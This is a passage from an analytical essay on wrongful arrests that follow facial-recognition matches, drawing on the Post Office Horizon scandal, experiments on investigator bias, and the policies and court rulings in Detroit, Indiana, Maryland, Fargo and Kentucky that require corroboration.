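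Warrant applications, like the complaint against Gatlin, often state only that someone "has been identified". A judge can't ask about a search she doesn't know took place. Her signature on the warrant then adds her authority to the lead. Officers in another state who find the name in a database of wanted people see a judge's order, and it is not their job to re-examine the evidence behind it.

When one American state asks another to hand over a suspect, the court in the arresting state generally checks whether the papers are in order and whether police have the person named in them, but not whether the evidence is convincing. If Kimberlee Williams, an innocent woman from Oklahoma, proves her identity, she confirms that she is the person Maryland wants, which makes it easier to send her there. By the time she reaches a court that can examine the case against her, she may have been in jail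 for months, and several officials will have relied on one another's decisions.

Each of them could honestly say somebody else had already identified her. Shared responsibility might make them less defensive, as the first prediction suggests, but it also means no one feels obliged to recheck the original match.

### The Post Office's defence of Horizon

The longest known case of officials standing by a program's output involves accounting software rather than facial recognition. The British Post Office introduced the software, Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Most of these branches were small businesses run by sub-postmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for many kinds of losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference and in many cases prosecuted. It could bring these cases itself,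 so it both investigated its own claimed losses and decided whom to charge.

A shortfall proved theft only if the Horizon software was right. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a given year someone steals from one branch in 1,000 and Horizon creates a false shortfall at two in 1,000. Ignoring honest mistakes at the counter, the chance that a shortfall is due to theft is one in three. An investigator who thought Horizon made such errors at only one branch in 100,000 would put that chance at 99 per cent and conclude that a sub-postmaster who denied stealing was almost certainly lying.

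The false figures then led to more apparent evidence against sub-postmasters. To open the next day, a sub-postmaster had to declare that the accounts were correct. Some who couldn't find the missing money signed anyway, and the Post Office charged them with false accounting. Others pleaded guilty to that charge in the hope of avoiding prison for theft. To outsiders, these signatures and pleas seemed to confirm that the software had correctly identified a dishonest person.

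Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer hoped the case would discourage other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". A conviction that depended on the software had become a reason not to question it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the records that could have provided such evidence.

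In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence on its behalf had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office had some of its past cases reviewed, but it didn't give Clarke's advice to the people it had convicted. It kept defending the Horizon software in a civil case until December 2019, when the High Court found that its errors could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

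The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The report also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

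The Post Office's defense of the software looks very much like escalation, and it lasted through several changes of management, as we would expect from Gunia and colleagues' experiments. But the Post Office also had ordinary reasons to resist. Every conviction it had won added to the compensation it might owe, and its whole network ran on the software. Someone who joined in 2015 and had never prosecuted anybody would still have had those reasons. The case shows that an institution can defend a program for years, but we can't tell from it how much of that came from a need to justify past decisions and how much from fear of the financial consequences.

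A face match should be easier to abandon than an accounting record. When a shop's watches are stolen, the theft is real even if the software matches the wrong person, whereas many of the thefts that Horizon seemed to show never happened. A wrongly matched person may have an alibi, a tattoo or the wrong height, while a sub-postmaster could prove very little without access to the system used to accuse her. Police can also admit that one match was wrong without casting doubt on every other arrest, because the standard warning already says that matches can be wrong. The Post Office had told courts that Horizon was reliable, so admitting a single error threatened all of its convictions. A police force that called its matches certain would have the same problem.

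## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Many police departments tell officers that a face match is only a lead. Yu and Wessler write that wrongful arrests have continued despite such policies, and most of the uncorroborated arrests that The Washington Post found broke department rules. Reformers have therefore tried to change how investigators reason about a suspect, or to forbid lineups and arrests until police have other evidence. Psychologists have tested several ways to change investigators' reasoning, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have measured whether requiring other evidence before a lineup or arrest prevents wrongful arrests.

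### Asking why the suspect might be innocent

A warning that a match is only a lead is unlikely to do much by itself. Lenz and colleagues cite a 2022 review which concluded that warning people about confirmation bias is not enough to reduce it, and that having them consider why their theory might be wrong works better.

This fits O'Brien's finding, in *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, that people were less biased after thinking of reasons their suspect might be innocent. Lenz and colleagues add that merely coming up with other theories did not help. They put O'Brien's effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. With an effect that large, about two times in three, a random person told to think of reasons for innocence would show less bias than a random person not told to.

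The two instructions might have different effects when the lead is a face match. A detective who has to name another suspect can pick the second face on the candidate list without learning anything about where the first man was. If she has to explain how the first man could be innocent, she may think that the robber isn't in the database, or that the man was at work. The first possibility should make her less likely to overrate the match, and the second could prompt her to check for an alibi.

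Later experiments have been less encouraging. In 2018 Eric Rassin, a Dutch legal psychologist, found that a pen-and-paper tool for weighing evidence against competing scenarios reduced bias. He and Niccolson didn't find the same benefit in a 2024 study of police officers and confession evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge a defendant in a murder case and to justify their decision, spell out their reasoning or try to disprove their conclusion. The instructions made no difference to how guilty the defendant seemed. People who spelled out their reasoning or tried to disprove their conclusion did consider the exculpatory evidence more, and those who considered it more were more likely to acquit. But people who already leaned towards acquittal may have paid more attention to that evidence.

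Some of the failures are only weak evidence against the methods. Lenz and colleagues note that in several studies the case file hadn't biased participants, so the remedy had nothing to correct. They also suspect that some participants who considered competing scenarios were still thinking mainly about one person.

*Have you considered the opposite?* reports a promising result with 100 sworn police officers. Some were told to consider the opposite of what they believed, and the others received no special instructions. The researchers measured the alternative hypotheses that the officers wrote down. Writing down hypotheses is very different from deciding whether to arrest someone, and officers who are asked to consider the opposite will naturally write more about it.

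### An outside critic

A detective may find her own doubts about a theory easier to dismiss than a colleague's. After the Schiedam case, the Dutch police began assigning a critic from outside the team to complex investigations, a practice called *tegenspraak*, or contradiction. The critic, also an investigator, examines whether the evidence supports the team's theories and decisions, whether the team has pursued other lines of inquiry, and whether it had good reasons for the theories it rejected.

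A critic could help with all the main sources of error. The critic can ask how reliable the match is, notice that nobody has requested the time-clock record, and challenge a weak reason for doubting it. He also has no arrest of his own to defend. But he needs to know how the suspect's name came up, which the file may not record.

The Dutch researcher Renze Salet studied the practice in large investigations. According to Lenz and colleagues' summary of the findings, it can encourage reflection and critical thinking, but its effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open team leaders are to criticism. This dependence is a serious weakness, because leaders who are already sure of the suspect are probably the ones who most need a critic and the least likely to listen to one. The study also does not show how many wrongful arrests the critics prevented.

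Staffing is another obstacle. A police force can spare an experienced investigator to review a murder case, but can hardly do so for every shoplifting case, and many of the known wrongful arrests after a face match involved theft or bank fraud. For these cases, having a supervisor ask a few fixed questions may be the most that police can manage.

A research poster from the Innocence Project (2019) lists other remedies. One is linear sequential unmasking, in which a forensic examiner describes the evidence from the crime before seeing any from the suspect. If Jennifer Coulson had first written down the distinctive features of the Detroit watch thief, she would have had less freedom to choose features that fitted Robert Williams. But she would still have been comparing the thief with people the software had chosen because they resembled him. According to the poster, most of these ideas need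 more testing.

### An experiment with German police

The most informative recent test, by Lenz and colleagues, involved 293 current and future German police officers. It examined two parts of the Scenario Reconstruction Method, which the Dutch police developed after the Schiedam case. Investigators who use the method first ask what happened, then who did it. They work out several scenarios from the evidence and look for facts that would rule each one out.

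All participants read a version of the Schiedam case in which the innocent suspect, here called Robert, had confessed. The surviving victim, a 12-year-old boy in this version, was also under suspicion. About half then named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against that person. The rest described two scenarios for what might have happened.

Next, all of them learned when Robert had clocked out of work, which made his guilt very unlikely. Some listed ways the new evidence supported their earlier answer, and others listed ways it contradicted that answer. Everyone then proposed three further steps for the investigation and gave reasons for them. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that Robert was guilty, and did the same for the boy and for an unknown person.

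The instructions made almost no difference to the average rating of Robert's guilt:

| First task | Looked for support | Looked for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Name a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Describe two scenarios | 44.3 | 44.7 |

The researchers expected the bottom right cell to have the lowest rating, but it had the highest. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The data were about six times as probable if the first task had no effect as if it had one.

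The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect, and participants had clearly read the material, since at least 95 per cent answered each attention check correctly. But the case file may not have created much tunnel vision about Robert. Of the 159 participants whose first answers clearly pointed to one suspect, more named the boy than named Robert. This split could also have hidden an effect of looking for contradictions. Doing so gave participants who suspected Robert a reason to lower their ratings of his guilt, but it gave those who suspected the boy a reason to doubt the boy's guilt, which might have made Robert look worse.

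The study also had no group without instructions, so it can compare thinking about scenarios with naming a suspect, but it can't show whether either is better than what police officers normally do.

Most participants were still in training, and their average police experience was about three years. More experience with serious crime might not have helped. Those who had worked in the criminal investigation office, which handles such crimes, rated Robert's guilt about nine points higher than the others. The researchers see this as a sign that experience can reinforce bias, though these officers may have had other reasons to take a confession seriously.

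### Why the next step could still matter

The instructions did seem to affect what participants wanted to do next. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could disprove a theory, and those who had described scenarios proposed more steps that concerned the evidence rather than a particular person. Each instruction also encouraged the other kind of step. Lenz and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had become more open-minded and were not just repeating their instructions.

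Steps that could disprove a theory matter more than steps that avoid focusing on one person. The researchers give the example of asking Robert's colleagues whether he left straight after clocking out. They would score that as focused on a suspect, but the answer could clear him. The same is true of asking an employer for the time-clock record of a man the algorithm has matched.

Better investigative steps could prevent wrongful arrests even if they don't change guilt ratings at first. In the earlier comparison, 60 of 100 men ranked first by a face search were innocent, and time-clock records could help 30 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that detectives normally request these records in 20 per cent of cases, and that an instruction to look for contradictions raises that to 40 per cent. They would then find records that could help 12 innocent men instead of six. But until the records arrived,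 a careful detective would put the chance of guilt at 40 per cent whether or not she had requested them, so a guilt rating taken before then would not reflect any of the benefit.

The German experiment doesn't show that this happens, because nobody carried out the proposed steps and participants never learned what those steps would have found. A detective also has to believe what she finds. Participants had already seen strong evidence that Robert was innocent, yet those who had looked for contradictions in their earlier answer were no less sure of his guilt than the others.

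Even the change in next steps is uncertain. Two people independently scored a fifth of the proposals and gave the same score only 56 per cent of the time when judging whether a step would confirm a theory or test it. When Lenz and colleagues analysed only the 237 participants who had clearly followed both instructions, the main effects became smaller and were no longer reliable. The smaller sample could explain some of that, but if the instructions improved people's reasoning, the effect should have been stronger among those who followed them.

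The full Scenario Reconstruction Method might work better than two brief instructions, because it guides a team through a whole investigation. Lenz and colleagues recommend testing it with teams over a whole investigation, and think such methods work best before investigators commit to a theory. A face search makes that timing difficult, since it can produce a name before anyone has reconstructed the crime. Police could delay the search, but they would lose time when the match was right.

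### What must exist before a lineup or an arrest

A rule that requires other evidence besides a match can stop a detective from making an arrest even if she is certain of the suspect's guilt. In principle, this makes it a good remedy for overrating a match, because it works even if she doesn't notice that she has overrated it. How much protection the rule gives depends on what counts as other evidence.

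The strictest rules considered here came from Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit. The settlement (ACLU, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024) requires an "independent and reliable basis" for a lineup that follows a face match. According to an ACLU summary (2024), this means evidence linking the suspect to the crime, and a match and a lineup identification together can never be enough for an arrest warrant. The city can't propose to weaken these protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement for the same period, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*.

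The Detroit rule directly addresses the problem of dependent evidence because it doesn't let a witness's choice of a lookalike confirm the software's choice. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests, half of the 14 on their list, that involved a lineup contaminated in this way.

Indiana's legislature adopted a narrower rule. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* forbids a lineup after a face match unless police have "other evidence" to support their belief about the suspect. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Its general standards limit each lineup to one suspect and require at least five fillers, according to BillTrack50's summary (2025).

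Yu and Wessler describe Indiana's protection as similar to Detroit's, but this provision restricts lineups, so a detective who skipped the lineup and sought a warrant based on a match and her own comparison of the photographs would not be breaking it. Police in Maryland did that with Kimberlee Williams. Requiring "other evidence" is also weaker than requiring "independent and reliable" evidence. A detective might argue that her own comparison is other evidence, although it depends on the same resemblance as the match.

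Under Maryland's law, as the ACLU of Maryland quotes it, a match can't be the only basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the grounds American police need for an arrest. Police also need "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". On one reading this is very strict, because the other evidence has to justify the arrest without the match. But a witness who picks the suspect from a lineup also makes a positive identification. The ACLU of Maryland wants the state's police policy to say that such a lineup isn't independent evidence. If it counted as independent, the law would allow police to arrest someone based on a match and a lineup identification, the combination that sent Robert Williams to jail.

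| Place | What the rule restricts | What police need besides the match | Whether a later lineup counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Lineups and arrest warrants | Independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime | No |
| Indiana | Lineups | Other evidence supporting the suspicion | No, because the evidence must come first |
| Maryland | Probable cause and identification | Additional, independently obtained evidence | Open to dispute |

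Independent evidence can still be weak. In the robbery example, finding a dark hooded top in the suspect's wardrobe raised the probability of guilt from 40 per cent to 50. The top is independent of the match because it has nothing to do with his face. If police then held a lineup and the witness picked him, the probability would rise only to 55 per cent, because the witness would often pick an innocent lookalike too. Stolen goods might be ten times as likely to turn up in a guilty man's flat as in an innocent man's. Finding them instead of the top would raise the probability from 40 per cent to 87, and the lineup would then add only two points. Almost all the protection comes from the strength of the other evidence, and the word "reliable" in Detroit's rule is the only part of these three rules that clearly addresses that strength.

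In August 2023, before the settlement, Detroit's police chief, James White, proposed a more specific test. According to Fortune (2024), he said there must be evidence outside the technology that the suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. This would have helped Kimberlee Williams, who was in Oklahoma, but not Kees B, who was near the scene and used a similar knife at work. Opportunity is a good test for excluding suspects, but many innocent people who live near a crime would pass it.

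The rules on what police need for an arrest don't necessarily make a detective look for evidence of innocence. A detective who must find something that links the suspect to the crime may search his flat but never call his employer to check for an alibi. The rules therefore do less to keep detectives from overlooking alibis than the question O'Brien asked her participants. They also can't stop a detective from explaining away an alibi once she has enough other evidence for a warrant.

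No published evaluation appears to show whether the Detroit rule has reduced wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler list three in Detroit before the settlement and none after it, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. Three known cases from the start of 2017 to June 2024 is about 0.4 a year. At that rate, there was about an even chance of seeing no new case in the nearly two years between the settlement and their list, even if the rule had no effect. Some cases also take years to become public.

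In the settlement, Detroit agreed to review its cases from 2017 to 2023 that involved face recognition. Fortune reports that police must notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The review could find people who pleaded guilty and whose cases never became news.

### Fargo's order and the limits of internal rules

Police departments can also change their own rules, as Fargo's did after the arrest of Angela Lipps. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports that in March 2026 Chief Dave Zibolski temporarily banned the use of other departments' face recognition. Investigators would also be trained to submit pictures and understand the results. Zibolski apologised for any damage to public trust, though not to Lipps herself. A week earlier, the department had said it used the right safeguards in the case.

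Under the ban, searches should go through the state and federal systems that Fargo's police already use. This may reduce the chance of a bad match, and detectives would know which picture the software had searched with, which they didn't know in the Lipps case. But the reported terms of the order don't specify what other evidence police need for an arrest. A trained analyst can also pick the wrong person, as Coulson did in Michigan. If that happened in Fargo, someone would still have to check whether the suspect had been in North Dakota. No published measurement shows whether the order has changed arrests.

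Internal rules are also easy to break. St. Louis's policy said officers should not use a match as the sole basis for any decision, but detectives made Christopher Gatlin their suspect because of one. Detroit police told Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that after Robert Williams's arrest they had created a face recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. That policy didn't prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023, if it was in force by then.

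Several sign-offs may add less protection than they seem to. If each supervisor checks only whether the two faces look alike, they will probably all approve the same lookalike. They would do better to divide the work, with one examining the quality of the picture and another checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

The consequences of breaking a policy also vary. A federal court can enforce the Detroit settlement, but under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Someone arrested in breach of such a policy needs another legal basis for a lawsuit, such as the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures.

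### Telling the court and the defence

Judges and juries can't allow for the weaknesses of a face search they don't know about. Criminal Legal News describes how a search can stay hidden even when prosecutors hand over most of their evidence. The prosecution's case may rest on things police found later, such as stolen property or a confession, and leave out how software led police to the defendant.

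Detroit's settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public. This goes further than most states' laws did in early 2025. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, police must keep records of all their face recognition examinations, in line with the rules on exculpatory evidence. Those records could show that another candidate ranked higher, or that the offender's face was badly blurred.

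The same Kentucky policy requires a minimum accuracy for the software in all demographic groups, based on NIST's tests, but leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. Such a standard could exclude bad programs, but an officer could not use it to judge how far to trust a match from a particular still, because NIST's main tests use much better pictures.

Disclosure mainly helps keep people from overrating a match or treating dependent evidence as independent. It can work well for a defendant with a determined lawyer. Brooke Lima had never heard of police using face recognition until she saw it mentioned in the report on Gatlin's case. She read up on the technology, consulted an expert and eventually persuaded a judge to exclude the lineup, but by then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail.

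Many defendants plead guilty before then. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, told Fortune that people charged on the basis of a face match and a lineup often face great pressure to do so. Disclosing the match to the judge who decides on the warrant would help earlier, provided the judge understood how reliable a match from a poor picture is. No study appears to have compared wrongful arrests in places with and without disclosure laws, and the comparison would be hard to make because disclosure also reveals more mistakes.

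### The ruling in Osorio's case

In November 2026, a federal judge addressed the missing information in a warrant application. After a face match, police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed he hadn't been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

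ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, says that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

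The ruling leaves open what Kilmer did, because a judge considering a request for dismissal generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has argued that his alleged conduct didn't violate clearly established law. The evidence may show that he had more than the match, or that he checked more than Osorio alleges.

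Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This matters for any lead whose origin is missing from the file. If other courts agree, a detective who writes only that a suspect "has been identified" could be personally liable for leaving out how. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the decision leaves open how much corroboration is enough. For example, a detective with a match and a lineup might argue that the lineup corroborated the match.

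According to the complaint, Florence's policy already treated face matches only as leads. The Washington Post had found four arrests the same department made without corroboration, but it isn't clear whether Osorio's was one of them. Osorio isn't on the ACLU's list, so his case brings the number of known cases, including Jason Vernau's, to at least 16. ID Tech also reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

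### The case for leaving it to officers

Louis Kelly, the prosecutor who wants officers to use common sense, works in the same part of Kentucky. Other police departments told The Washington Post that their officers can judge whether two photographs show the same person. Police also credit face recognition with helping solve difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

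A reasonable argument for this view is that cases differ too much for a rule to anticipate them all. In one case, a sharp photograph of the offender may show a rare scar that the suspect also has. In another, an officer may have spoken to the offender in person, as the undercover detectives did in Willie Lynch's case. A rule that ignored such differences could prevent sound arrests and make victims wait while police looked for evidence that added little.

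How much harm a strict rule does depends on how often matches are right. Suppose police can find independent evidence against 60 per cent of guilty suspects and 10 per cent of innocent ones, and without a rule would arrest everyone the software ranked first. If 40 of 100 top-ranked suspects are guilty, as in the robbery example, a rule requiring such evidence would spare 54 innocent people and delay or prevent the arrest of 16 guilty ones. If 95 are guilty, it would spare four or five innocent people and delay or prevent the arrest of 38 guilty ones. Kelly's position is much easier to defend in the second case.

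Officers who used good judgement would do better than these figures suggest, because they wouldn't arrest everyone. But to judge well, they need to know how often police matches are right, and nobody has measured that. They also seldom learn about their mistakes, and the experiments with face pairs show that people often accept a lookalike. The investigation of the Capitol attack supports corroboration more than it supports leaving the decision to officers, because federal investigators also gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence.

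Some police agencies agree that officers need more than a match. The St. Louis County police told The Washington Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. The Michigan State Police said they rely on local investigators to corroborate the leads the state police provide. In Robert Williams's case, the corroboration came from the security guard, who picked him from the lineup.
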